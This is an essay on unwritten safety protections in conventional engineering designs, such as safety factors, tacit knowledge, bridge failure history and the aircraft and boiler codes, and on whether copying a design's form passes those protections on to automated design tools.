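# Unwritten safety knowledge in established engineering designs

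## What the claim says about unwritten protections in ordinary designs

A builder chooses a solid timber joist thick enough to carry a floor. In a fire, that thickness also delays the floor's collapse, because the wood takes time to burn through. The drawing gives the joist's size and the floor's load but contains nothing about fire.

Many engineers hold that ordinary designs are full of unwritten protections, which are features that prevent harm although no code, specification or drawing note states that this is their purpose. The belief rests on the fact that engineers seldom start from scratch. Duffy and Legler (1998), in *A Methodology for Rationalising Past Designs for Re-Use*, call reuse endemic in design, and *Memory of past designs* (2006) notes that empirical studies of designers stress their memory of earlier solutions. If so, old designs should contain much of what a profession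 has learned. Shahin, Andrews and Sivaloganathan (1999), in *A design reuse system*, call successful past design the largest accumulation of expertise in manufacturing. Historians of engineering, including Walter Vincenti, Eugene Ferguson and Henry Petroski, have studied how designers carried experience from one design to the next.

The claim contains three propositions, which need separate evidence:

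- Existence: ordinary designs contain protections that no document states.
- Origin: past failures put those protections there.
- Transmission: whoever copies the form of a design gets its protections too.

The claims about existence, origin and transmission can each be true without the others. The joist may be thick because of the sizes that sawmills cut, in which case the protection exists but did not come from past fires. A workshop may have learned from broken shafts to cool its steel slowly after forging. That protection came from failure, but a competitor who measures a finished shaft and copies its shape will not get it. A test in which old floors outlast new ones in a furnace therefore supports the claim about existence, but not the claims about origin or transmission.

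The question has become practical because programs now generate physical designs from stated objectives. An optimizer is any process, human or automatic, that searches for the design that scores best on a stated objective within stated constraints, such as the lightest bracket that carries a given load. A generative model is a program trained on existing designs to produce new ones that resemble them. People who write objectives leave things out, and one proposed safeguard is to keep new designs close to conventional ones, in the hope that convention covers the hazards the objective omits. This safeguard works only if existence and transmission both hold. It also has to work through surface form, which is what a copier can see or measure of a design (shape, dimensions, layout, parts list) without knowing the reasons for it. Those reasons, recorded or not, make up the design rationale, and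 they are often missing from the data. Baxter, Gao and Case (2007) observe in *An engineering design knowledge reuse methodology using process modelling* that many earlier systems for reusing design knowledge dealt only with geometry.

### Safety factors, margins and reserves

Suppose a steel rod hangs a machine from a roof beam, and the maximum service load on its drawing is 20 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of two tonnes. The factor of safety is the calculated failure load divided by the load allowed in service. If the company requires a factor of at least 3, the calculated failure load must be at least 60 kN. The nearest rod in stock has a calculated failure load of 75 kN, so the actual factor is 75/20, or 3.75.

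The additional 15 kN is margin, the amount by which a design exceeds its stated requirements. Steel also tends to be stronger than the minimum its maker guarantees. If the rod breaks at 85 kN in a testing machine, the last 10 kN is reserve strength, the amount by which a real structure's strength exceeds the strength calculated in its design.

An optimizer that minimises weight, with the company's rule as its only constraint, will thin the rod until the calculated failure load is 60 kN, which removes the margin. Most of the reserve strength remains as long as the buyer keeps to the same steel, though it shrinks with the rod to about 8 kN. If the margin happened to protect against workers hanging a hoist from the same rod, the design loses that protection but still meets every stated requirement.

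Redundancy and detailing concern arrangement more than quantity. Redundancy means having a second path or part that takes over when the first fails, such as another rod beside the first. Detailing is the design of joints, edges, reinforcement and other local features, such as the washer under a nut or the radius where a thread ends. Designers often decide such things by habit rather than calculation.

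The literature uses these terms more loosely than the definitions above. In their review *Margins in design*, Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues (2023) define margin in much the same way, as the difference between the minimum value a design parameter needs and its actual capability. They also list about two dozen related terms, including a "safety margin" that means strength minus stress (75 − 20 = 55 kN for the rod). More relevant here, they distinguish margins that designers add on purpose from those that arise by accident. Standard parts and off-the-shelf components have their own margins, and teams working on one product add allowances without knowing what other teams have already added.

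### Three ways a protection can be unwritten

Engineers may know about a protection and never record it. For example, a designer might thicken a bracket because fitters will stand on it, mention this to a colleague, and put only the thickness on the drawing. Brahma and colleagues describe engineers' understanding of margins as often tacit and informal. Writing more down would help less than expected. Carro Saavedra and Lindemann, in *Increasing the Amount of Knowledge Reuse from Engineering Design Repositories*, cite a 2010 survey in which 80% of companies had tried to collect lessons learned, and more than half did not reuse them well.

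A rule can also stay in use after the reason for it is forgotten. Suppose an office standard requires 6 mm plate for a tank, although the strength calculation shows that 4 mm is enough. The engineer who wrote the standard had seen tanks rust through, but did not record the reason and has since retired. A successor who wants to save weight cannot tell whether the extra 2 mm matters.

In other cases, nobody ever knew the full safety margin. If two teams each add 10% to the same load without telling each other, the product ends up with 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the capacity it needs, a 21% margin that no one chose or could report.

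The distinction affects how an investigator could find the protection. Interviews can recover what engineers know but have not recorded. If the reason has been lost, the investigator can look for it in an archive, provided the papers survive. If nobody ever knew about the protection, only a test, an analysis or a failure will reveal it.

### Tacit knowledge

Writers on this subject usually use the idea of tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with skills. A cyclist knows how to keep his balance but cannot explain how he does it, and he may ride perfectly well with a wrong theory of it. Polanyi explains this by two kinds of awareness. We attend to the whole performance (focal awareness) while relying on its parts (subsidiary awareness),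 and we know the parts only through what they contribute. Recognising a face works the same way. The British police of his day had witnesses assemble a likeness from a slide file of 550 facial features, but the result was still only one clue among others.

*Past Designs as Repositories of Tacit Collective Knowledge* (2023) applies this to engineering. It argues that engineers access much of what they know by recognizing features and situations in familiar designs, and it uses their reasoning about margins as its example. An engineer who judges a bracket too thin by looking at it, before calculating anything, would be a case of this.

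In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divided Polanyi's idea into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe with enough effort, but they may be keeping it secret or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle or a welder's steadiness of hand. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the proper use of a language. Replying to reviewers in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), Collins held that the relational and somatic kinds can in principle become explicit, but that the collective kind cannot, as far as anyone can foresee. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes the collective kind, arguing that Collins's evidence involves only social interaction, which does not establish that a group as such knows anything.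 The relational kind matters most for protections in hardware because it is the kind that better records could capture.

Collins's best evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (1974), in which he followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of high-pressure gas laser. He located seven in Britain in 1971 and later interviewed at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. One group built what was, so far as they could see, an exact copy of a working laser. It failed, and they gave up without finding out why. In another case, success depended on the inductance (resistance to changes in current) of a transformer that people at the time thought insignificant.

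Copiers also made the opposite mistake. A source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. A copier who doesn't know the reasons for a design can therefore drop a feature that matters or labour to keep one that does not.

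Copying a design sometimes passes on a feature that neither the copier nor the original builder understands. In a 2010 magazine article quoted in the blog post *Harry Collins in the New Scientist* (2010), Collins recalled that early builders of the laser did not necessarily know that the inductance of its top lead mattered. By copying existing designs, they "built in successful short top leads without knowing why". In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) calls this unrecognised knowledge and gives the varnish on Stradivarius violins as another example.

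The same paper describes a case in which the form was published but still not conveyed to readers. For about twenty years, a Moscow group had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly, but no Western laboratory could match the measurement until 1999. One of the group's methods was to hang the crystal on a very short thread. A published diagram showed the short thread, but, as Collins remarks, a reader could easily take it as schematic. The Glasgow group learned the right length by watching a Russian colleague at work.

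*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects to the example of the top lead. If no one knew that the length of the lead mattered, then no one had knowledge of it, tacit or otherwise, and the short leads were simply a feature of a copying process. The objection seems right and useful here. A protection that nobody ever knew about is a property of the object, so it can disappear without anyone forgetting anything. "Unwritten protection" is therefore a wider term than "tacit knowledge".

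### Where a protection resides

Whether someone copying a design reproduces a protection depends a good deal on where in the design it lies. Some protections are part of the geometry, such as the depth of a joist or a rounded corner that keeps a crack from starting. A careful copyist has a fair chance of reproducing these, but may leave out the rounding if they think it is decorative.

Other unwritten protections come from materials and manufacturing. The steel rod's 10 kN of reserve strength came from the mill, so a purchasing department can lose it by switching suppliers, without any change to the drawing.

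A design's safety may also depend on where and how it is used. A water pipe in a heated cellar does not freeze, but even an exact copy may burst in its first winter in an open garage, because the heat of the cellar protected the original.

Finally, unwritten protections can come from checking and inspection. Suppose a bearing needs grease every six months. The mechanic who greases it also sees the shaft and notices any cracks. A sealed bearing that needs no grease is better by every figure in the catalogue, but it removes the regular visit during which the mechanic would see the shaft.

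### How selection could store protections in designs

The origin proposition holds that protections enter designs through failures, without anyone writing down why. The usual account of how this happens resembles natural selection. Builders abandon designs that fail and copy those that survive. After enough rounds, the surviving designs contain features that guard against whatever destroyed the others, even if no builder could explain what those features do.

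For this to work, the hazard has to be frequent enough for designs of that form to meet it, someone has to notice the failure and connect it with the form, and the response has to change the form. A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Let *N* be the number of structures of a given form, *T* the years they stand, and *p* the yearly chance that one of them fails for want of some protection. Let *q* be the share of those failures that someone traces to the missing feature, and *r* the share of traced failures after which designers change the form. The expected number of corrections is then

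*N* × *T* × *p* × *q* × *r*.

If *p* is one in 10,000, the expected number of failures among 100,000 houses over 40 years is 400. Even if *q* is only 0.1 and *r* only 0.25, builders correct the form about ten times. For 50 long-span roofs with the same *p* over the same period, the expected number of failures is 0.2. If failures are independent, the chance of no failure at all is about 82%, so forty years of good service is very weak evidence that the protection is there.

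The values of *q* and *r* can be small, for example because an inquiry blames the operator, or because the owner puts up a warning sign and rebuilds as before. Boilers were a favourable case because they were numerous and their failures were hard to overlook. Brahma and colleagues report that serious explosions in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries drove the adoption of a factor of safety.

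Selection also keeps habits that do nothing but happen to accompany useful protections, and a design's survival does not show which are which. The American aircraft engineer Shanley faced a version of this problem in 1932, when he had to rationalise the strength requirements for civil aeroplanes. His notes, cited by Brahma and colleagues, show that he based his factor of 1.5 on earlier aircraft with good service records. This factor reflects the hazards those aircraft had met but does not identify them.

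Faults in Collins's lasers show up sooner than faults in most safety features. A laser with a bad lead does not work, so its builder finds out on the bench. A floor with thinner joists carries furniture just as well as the old one until there is a fire, so the builder who thinned them sees no sign of a problem, and others may copy the new floor many times before the first fire.

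## What historians of engineering found in the archives

Most of what historians know about unwritten engineering knowledge comes from test reports, committee papers, letters and interviews. Walter Vincenti drew on such material for *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), a book of five case studies from American aviation between 1908 and 1953. He had himself been a research engineer from 1940 to 1957 at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aeronautical research agency.

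Vincenti argues that engineers produce knowledge of their own rather than simply applying what scientists discover. He sorts this knowledge into six categories: fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations, and design instrumentalities (the procedures and habits of thought that designers work by). Unwritten protections would mostly fall under practical considerations, which designers learn from production and service. His cases all come from what he calls normal design, in which engineers improve a device whose general arrangement they already accept, and the claim about conventional designs concerns the same kind of work.

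### Riveters' hands and pilots' opinions

One of Vincenti's case studies follows the change to flush rivets. Domed rivet heads on an aircraft's aluminium skin cause drag, so American manufacturers began to set the heads level with the surface. To seat a head, they had to cut a conical recess into a thick sheet or press a dimple into a thin one, and designers repeatedly had to change the joint to meet the needs of the workshop. The last step depended on the mechanics, who developed a feel for how much pressure to apply. Vincenti treats that feel as tacit knowledge, and a rival who copied the drawing would not have obtained it.

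The skill somewhat affected safety, since a badly driven rivet makes a weak joint. But manufacturers wanted flush rivets for speed, and the difficulties in the case were mainly in production.

The study of flying qualities is more closely related to safety. Pilots could tell which aeroplanes handled well and which handled dangerously, but at first they could not explain to designers what to build. Vincenti describes seven steps by which pilots' opinions became specifications. Engineers and pilots became familiar with the aircraft and recognised the problem. They then identified the variables that mattered, and developed instruments and piloting techniques to measure them in flight. Meanwhile, the pilots' opinions became more precise. The researchers combined all this into a deliberate programme, measured a cross-section of existing aircraft, and compared the measurements with pilots' opinions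 of each one to produce general specifications.

One quantity that came out of this work was the force a pilot must apply to the stick for each additional *g* of acceleration. Too much force makes the aeroplane exhausting to fly, and too little lets a pilot overload the wings by accident. Pilots could feel the protection a heavy stick gave them before anyone had quantified it. Once the required force was in a specification, a designer who had never flown could provide that protection. Some tacit knowledge can be made explicit if someone funds the research, which in this case took about 25 years.

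A third case is the Davis wing, which manufacturers used successfully although nobody at the time understood why it performed well. Its inventor had no formal engineering training and no theory that could explain it. The wing resembles the short leads in Collins's lasers, which also worked for reasons their builder did not know, and its benefit was again in performance.

### Selection by trial and by calculation

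Vincenti explains the growth of engineering knowledge as "blind variation and selective retention", a phrase from the psychologist Donald Campbell. In *What Engineers Know*, a 1997 interview in Invention & Technology, he said that the variation is not random, because engineers choose what to try, but it is "blind" because they cannot foresee how anything really new will turn out.

Engineers can also reject design variations before they enter service. Vincenti contrasts the Wright brothers with their French rivals, who had little taste for theory and could find out whether a variation worked only by flying it. The Wrights used analysis and experiment to reject many variations on the ground, which Vincenti calls vicarious trial. Service exposes a design to whatever hazards come along, whereas a wind tunnel or a calculation tests it only under conditions an engineer chose. Beyond the cases he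 studied, Vincenti's model therefore implies that as vicarious trials replace direct ones, designers get better faster at whatever they measure, while selection for protections they do not measure grows weaker.

Vincenti's work on the Britannia Bridge in Wales, from the late 1840s, suggests that engineering knowledge can spread separately from the design that produced it. The railway engineer Robert Stephenson needed to carry trains over the Menai Strait. Engineers thought a suspension bridge too flexible for trains, and an arch would have blocked the masts of naval ships. He and his colleagues settled on two wrought-iron box beams, with unsupported spans of 450 feet, and ran the trains through the inside. Their tests showed that the thin upper plates buckled under compression, a problem that no one had studied. Because the experimenters had separated their findings from the bridge's design,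 builders of cranes, ships, and eventually aircraft used them, even though very few engineers built another bridge of that type.

### Did calculation displace judgment?

Eugene Ferguson, another historian of technology, thought that engineers were losing the knowledge they could not put into equations. In *Engineering and the Mind's Eye* (1992), he argued that since the Second World War the engineering sciences, which had higher status and were easier to teach, had displaced visual and practical learning. His article *How Engineers Lose Touch*, in *Invention & Technology*, describes the change. Until the 1960s, American students drew machines, worked in foundries and metal shops, and toured factories. By the 1980s, their teachers had replaced drawing and shop practice with computer analysis. Ferguson added that users of a commercial analysis program cannot easily discover all the assumptions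 its programmer made.

Ferguson relies on failures for evidence. In 1978 the roof of the Hartford Civic Center collapsed under snow, a few hours after several thousand people watched a basketball game there. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel rods that engineers seldom attempted before computers could analyse it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a lamp on the control panel indicated that a relief valve had been sent a signal to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Ferguson also includes General Electric's refrigerator compressors, whose makers discounted an experienced technician's doubts.

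These cases fit the thesis less well than they seem to. Space frames were so rare that the Hartford designers had hardly any tradition to forget. Ferguson himself discusses the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which fell in 1940. The engineers of both had trained long before computers. He gives no failure rates for the two periods, so readers cannot tell whether judgment got worse or engineers were attempting harder projects.

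Other writers support his view that faulty judgment causes more failures than faulty arithmetic. In *Failed Bridges*, the bridge engineer who blogs as Happy Pontist (2010) quotes the author Scheer, who found hardly any collapse that more detailed calculation would have prevented. In *Analysis of Structural Failures*, Blockley (1977) assessed 23 major structural accidents and found that human error of one kind or another was dominant. Neither finding implies that earlier generations had better judgment.

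*References to past designs* (Eckert, Stacey and Earl, 2005) offers a more direct but small comparison. Among 20 helicopter designers, those who had trained as apprentices said they pictured problems as solid objects based on designs they knew, while several university-trained analysts said they thought in terms of relationships between parameters. Ferguson's thesis predicts this difference, but Eckert and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal, and it does not indicate which group made safer helicopters.

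### How success stripped the suspension bridge

Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering at Duke University, traced the danger to success. In *Design as Obviating Failure*, he argues that designing something means anticipating how it could fail and preventing it, so designers learn more from collapses than from structures that stay standing.

His main example is the suspension bridge. In 1841 John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, published a paper on suspension bridges that the wind had damaged or destroyed. He gave his own bridges deep stiffening trusses and diagonal stays to hold the deck steady. These bridges served so well that later engineers began to think them overdesigned, and believed they could make bridges cheaper and more elegant by using less material.

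According to the historian David Billington, whose account Ferguson retells, the decisive step came in the 1920s, when O. H. Ammann left the stiffening trusses out of the George Washington Bridge in New York. The bridge was steady in the wind, which Petroski attributes solely to the weight of its eight-lane deck, 31,000 pounds per foot. Other engineers applied Ammann's reasoning to narrower and lighter bridges. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot and had more than twice the length-to-width ratio of Ammann's bridge, and it tore apart in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

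The engineers of the 1930s had copied a visible feature, the slender, unstiffened deck, without the mass that made it safe. This is good evidence against the transmission proposition. It is weaker evidence for unwritten knowledge, because Roebling had published his reasons, and Billington found printed accounts of nineteenth-century failures that closely resembled the film of the Tacoma collapse. Some prominent bridge engineers rejected Billington's history as an attack on Ammann and his contemporaries, so who was to blame remains in dispute.

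Petroski thinks a near copy of a design will usually hold up in a nearly identical setting, because both the original and the copy have some safety margin to spare. He presents this as an experienced engineer's judgment and gives no figures for it.

### The thirty-year pattern

Petroski also popularised an idea from Paul Sibly's doctoral thesis at the University of London and a 1977 paper by Sibly and his supervisor, A. C. Walker. They noticed that major bridge failures had occurred about thirty years apart. The forensic engineer Sean Brady sets out the cases in *The 30 year failure cycle* (2013).

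| Year | Bridge | Form | Cause of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Trussed cast-iron girder | Girders buckled sideways |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Wind load, among other factors |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Compression members buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, USA | Suspension | Wind-driven oscillation |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Thin plates buckled |

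Sibly and Walker's explanation is that some factor mattered little in early examples of each form. Designers made the form longer or lighter until that factor became critical, by which time they had forgotten what their methods assumed. For example, the builders of the Dee Bridge added wrought-iron ties that they believed gave the cast-iron beams reserve strength, but the ties actually put extra compression and bending into the beams. The government inspector disliked this type of bridge but, according to Petroski in American Scientist (2004), more or less admitted passing it because so many similar ones seemed to be standing up.

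The gaps of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years look far too even for chance. If one keeps the first and last dates and places the other three at random between them, the probability that all four gaps fall between 28 and 33 years is about 1 in 4,000.

That figure means little, however, because Sibly and Walker did not draw their cases at random. Brady reports that they examined 143 accidents. Petroski describes the thesis as a study of four types of large metal bridge that ended in dramatic collapse, with the 1970 failure discussed briefly at the end. Choosing five cases from a long list leaves a lot of freedom. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* has entries for most years since the 1880s, including 1887, 1907, 1927, 1947 and 1967, which would make a perfect twenty-year cycle. The Tay Bridge also doesn't fit the explanation well. None of its spans exceeded what engineers had already built, and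 its designer had assumed far too little wind. Sibly and Walker called the timing "a point for discussion" and not a serious observation.

The pattern has had one real test. In 1993 Petroski used it to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically around 2000, as the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported. None did. He then proposed that two new footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, fulfilled the prediction, because both swayed so badly under pedestrians that the authorities closed them. Neither fell. An article from the American Institute of Steel Construction, AISC (2006), says only that the London closure could count as a major failure, and puts the next one around 2030.

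After the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover magazine that the date "might still be in the range". Brady reports that he later excluded it because undersized connecting plates caused the collapse and no new kind of behaviour was involved. Utne Reader's *"Good Enough" Bridges Aren't Good Enough* nevertheless includes I-35W as an example of the cycle. The pattern is hard to refute because a closure can count in place of a collapse, and its followers disagree about which collapses count.

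Sibly and Walker's explanation is more credible than the timing they proposed, but it lacks a comparison group. In *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), Petroski reports that each collapse came at a time of growing spans, greater slenderness, more confidence in analysis or falling factors of safety. Cable-stayed bridges in the 1990s also had growing spans and slimmer decks, and their vibrating cables were a warning. Engineers fitted dampers, and the bridges stood. Nobody can say how dangerous such a period is without knowing how many bridge forms went through one unharmed.

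### What working engineers take from past designs

Eckert and Stacey study living designers, so they can ask them about reasoning that a historian would have to reconstruct. From 1999, Eckert and other researchers at Cambridge interviewed nearly 100 engineers and managers in seven large British aerospace and automotive companies. They spent the most time at Perkins, which makes diesel engines for tractors, diggers and generators.

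Perkins could build more than 30,000 configurations of one engine, too many to name, so its designers described a new engine by referring to old ones, such as one customer's tractor engine with the flywheel from another's. The chief conceptual designer, who had been there for decades, judged a proposed change by remembering where earlier changes had caused trouble. The company was also developing a "confidence measure" for new parts. The more a part resembled an existing one, the less testing engineers needed before they felt sure of it, though they still had to do the tests required for safety.

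The engineers sometimes trusted other firms' designs in the same way. When they could not decide between one large strut and several small ones, they found that a competitor used several and did the same. Eckert and colleagues report that engineers making such choices assumed a competitor must have tested a standard solution before using it. If the competitor's engineers had assumed the same about another firm, an industry could settle on a layout that no one had tested.

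Designers also carry forward features whose purpose they have forgotten or never knew, because they fear that the product will stop working if they change anything. This caution would preserve real protections along with useless features. A borrowed feature also brings assumptions about materials, manufacture and conditions of use, some of which may be false for the new product.

In *Past Designs as Repositories of Tacit Collective Knowledge*, Stacey and Eckert argue most directly that a significant part of what engineers know is contained in past designs already familiar to them. They use the example of margins to show why this matters.

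Suppose a customer wants 10% more power from an engine with its present crankshaft. A drawing gives the shaft's diameter but not how much more load it can take. An engineer who remembers the same shaft in a more powerful digger has a fair idea of the margin. She also knows that off-road engines, unlike car engines, run at full capacity most of the time, so she would learn much less from a similar shaft in a car. Someone copying the shaft from its geometry alone would know none of this. On Stacey and Eckert's account, much of the knowledge is therefore held by the engineer who recognises the design. Their argument supports the existence of unwritten knowledge more strongly than it supports the claim that surface form transmits it.

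### Warnings that designers did not see

Engineers can miss a safety warning even when it is written down. Cohen (2018), in *Recurring Structural Failures*, describes high-strength steel rods that engineers chose for a marine structure in the early 2000s and had galvanized to prevent rust. The rods broke soon after installation because galvanizing had led to hydrogen embrittlement and stress corrosion. Since 1974, an American materials standard had contained a warning about embrittlement in galvanized steel above a certain strength, roughly that of these rods, but the designers did not recognise that the warning applied to the rods.

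In her second example, engineers spread a hazard by following a textbook convention. Textbooks from the 1970s onward showed steel buildings with their earthquake resistance concentrated in a few frames, which saved labour. Those frames needed very large members, and nobody had tested welded joints of that size in a laboratory. According to Cohen, most of the welds that fractured before and during the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California were in such joints.

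Over more than thirty years, Cohen has collected eight kinds of neglected knowledge, with resulting errors that include failing to let structures shed water and believing that concrete is impermeable. Her evidence, like Ferguson's, consists of failures. The case of the rods is difficult for others to check because it comes from a sealed lawsuit and she had to fictionalise the participants.

### What the papers leave out

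Historians can use archives and interviews to establish that engineers relied on knowledge they had not recorded, as did the riveters and test pilots Vincenti studied, but they have trouble recovering the knowledge itself. Vincenti said that the choice of what to test for the Britannia Bridge involved a process "hidden from historical examination". Interviews don't fully solve this problem. Eckert and colleagues cite the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who watched biologists at work and found that they later remembered little of the reasoning behind their findings.

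The papers rarely allow the comparisons a historian would need to measure how much harm the knowledge prevented. To measure how much Roebling's trusses helped, for example, a historian would have to know how many bridges with and without them met similar winds. Even the count of failures depends on who kept it. Aldrich (1999) found that many nineteenth-century American engineers did not count a bridge as having failed if a train had knocked it down. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* suggests that New York's unusually high number of collapses in a modern American database may simply reflect more diligent reporting by the state.

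The surviving papers also cover failures more fully than successes. When the Quebec Bridge fell, a royal commission investigated, and historians gained a thick file. No one holds an inquiry into a brace that prevents a collapse, or into one that does nothing. If a designer leaves out a useless brace and the bridge stands for a century, the only trace of that decision may be a slightly lower steel bill.

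## Where safety factors and rules of thumb came from

The origin of a numerical rule is easier to trace than that of a single brace or truss, because committees publish such rules, revise them and sometimes give reasons. A historian can ask whether a failure led to the rule, whether anyone still knows the reason for it, and whether following it still prevents harm.

### The aircraft factor of 1.5

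American regulations require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, the greatest load its designers expect in service. If the limit load on a wing is 100 kN, the wing must carry that without harmful permanent bending, and it must not break below 150 kN.

Earlier factors were higher, at least on paper. In 1900 Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building his machine to sustain about five times his weight. By the 1920s American designers assumed a factor of 2, but *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history written for the US Air Force, shows that pilots could use up nearly all of that margin. In a 1924 test James Doolittle pulled up so sharply that he put 7.8 g on an aeroplane whose design load was 8.5 g, which left a real factor of about 1.1.

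The Air Corps, then the army's flying branch, introduced a safety factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and for the whole structure in 1934. Flight tests gave the number little support. When engineers measured the loads on the tail of a pursuit aeroplane, they got about two-thirds of the design load. The first team to report the results assumed that the factor should be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. A second team used the same measurements, assumed a factor of 1.5, and concluded that 1.5 was about right.

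The popular explanation that 1.5 came from aluminium is folklore. It rests on the alloy 24ST, which manufacturers adopted in the 1930s and which breaks at about 1.5 times its yield stress, the stress at which it begins to stretch permanently. A part made of 24ST that just avoids yielding at limit load would therefore have a factor of 1.5 automatically. But the Air Corps was already using 1.5 for tails when 24ST came in, and the previous alloy would have given 1.7. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) lists ratios of breaking stress to yield stress from 1.25 to 1.85 for the woods, steels and aluminium alloys of the period. The match with 24ST probably did make 1.5 easier to accept.

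Others have argued that pilots had presumably stayed below about two-thirds of the design load, because few aeroplanes in service had bent permanently. Shanley, who worked on the civil requirements, doubted this reasoning because compression members fail by buckling and tension members usually fail at their joints. He preferred a factor of 1.5 over 2 because it allowed a higher limit load, and he noted that it imposed no penalty on existing aeroplanes.

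The best-supported account comes from A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps structural specification of 1936. He recalled that pilots were flying to two-thirds of the ultimate load, and sometimes beyond, without damage, so engineers gradually accepted a lower factor. The number came from what he called "an opinion" about what was typical of service flying, rather than from a crash.

Engineers soon disagreed about what the factor was for. In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps' engineering centre, considered lowering it. He thought it was simply the ratio of a metal's breaking strength to its yield stress, and that ratio was smaller in newer alloys. He left it alone after hearing that it also allowed for fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in the thickness of the metal, and might help an aeroplane survive shellfire. More recently, the NASA engineers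 Zipay, Modlin and Larsen hold in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that the factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts at the thin end of their tolerance. They call it a misconception that the factor covers errors in analysis, although that was one of the reasons for keeping it in 1939. Fatigue eventually got its own rules. According to TU Delft's *Design philosophies* (2018), designers at first relied on judgment to make structures strong enough, and experience later forced them to consider how strength degrades in service.

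It is hard to measure whether the 1.5 factor still protects anyone. Zipay and colleagues list airliners that broke up under loads above the limit, mostly in storms, and others that survived. One survivor, a China Airlines Boeing 747, fell about 30,000 feet in 1985, with forces on board reaching 5 g. Airliners normally have a limit of 2.5 g, which the factor raises to only 3.75 g. The strength beyond that must have come from reserves in the structure, or from the aircraft weighing less than the design assumed. Such cases show that strength above the limit load can save an aircraft, but they cannot show that 1.5 is a better choice than 1.4 or 1.6.

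The weight saved by a lower safety factor is easier to calculate. Modlin and Zipay estimate that a factor of 1.4 would cut structural weight by 4%, and a factor of 1.25 would cut it by 10.5%. An optimizer that could choose the factor would lower it to save weight unless its objective also accounted for rare overloads.

Spacecraft engineers have used a safety factor of 1.4 for decades. Air Force engineers chose it for the booster of the X-20 spaceplane, together with a second rule that the structure must not yield below 1.1 times the limit load. NASA's programmes kept the 1.4 but relaxed the second figure to 1.0. For an alloy that breaks at 1.5 times its yield stress, the original rules required a breaking strength of at least 1.65 times the limit load (1.1 × 1.5), while the relaxed rules require only 1.5 times.

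Early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers agreed that modifications to Air Force payloads could be certified by calculation alone, provided the safety factor was 2.0. Those payloads had already passed strength tests, but other designers then applied the figure to structures that had never been tested.

In *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, Larsen and Raju propose that designers apply separate factors to loads and to strengths, and calibrate each to how much that quantity varies. This would record more of the reasoning behind each factor's value, but only for variations that somebody has studied.

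### The boiler code: from 5 to 3.5

American boiler rules owe a good deal to failures. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon passed a boiler law. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write standard specifications for boilers.

The code sets the stress that designers may use by dividing a steel's tensile strength by a factor, which has fallen from 5 to 4 and then to 3.5. For a steel that breaks at 420 megapascals (MPa), the permitted stress has risen from 84 to 105 to 120 MPa. The required thickness is roughly inversely proportional to the permitted stress, so a wall that had to be 20 mm thick under the first factor can be 16 mm under the second and 14 mm under the third.

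Engineers usually attribute the first cut in the safety factor to an emergency measure during the steel shortages of the Second World War. If so, the committee lowered the factor for an economic reason, and evidence that the vessels could withstand the change came later. This history is not common knowledge even among people who use the code. In *ASME SEC VIII Div 1 & 2 Allowable stress criteria history*, on an engineers' forum, DK44 dated the change to 1980 and asked others for corrections.

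The reasons for the second cut are clearer. The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), which summarises an article in ASME's magazine, attributes the 1999 change to half a century of progress in steelmaking, fracture toughness, welding and non-destructive inspection. ASME kept a separate limit of two-thirds of the yield strength, so the cut changed nothing where that limit governs. It also kept the limits for vessels hot enough to creep, or stretch slowly under a steady load.

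Engineers had learned more about some of the uncertainties that the old factor covered, which is a sound reason to reduce it, but the factor may have covered others too. In the foreword to its 1943 code, ASME listed "a margin for deterioration in service" as one aim of the rules. The reasons for the 1999 cut concern how well manufacturers make and check a vessel, not decades of rust and wear. Designers normally add a separate allowance for corrosion, so the cut may have done no harm in this respect, but those reasons do not establish that.

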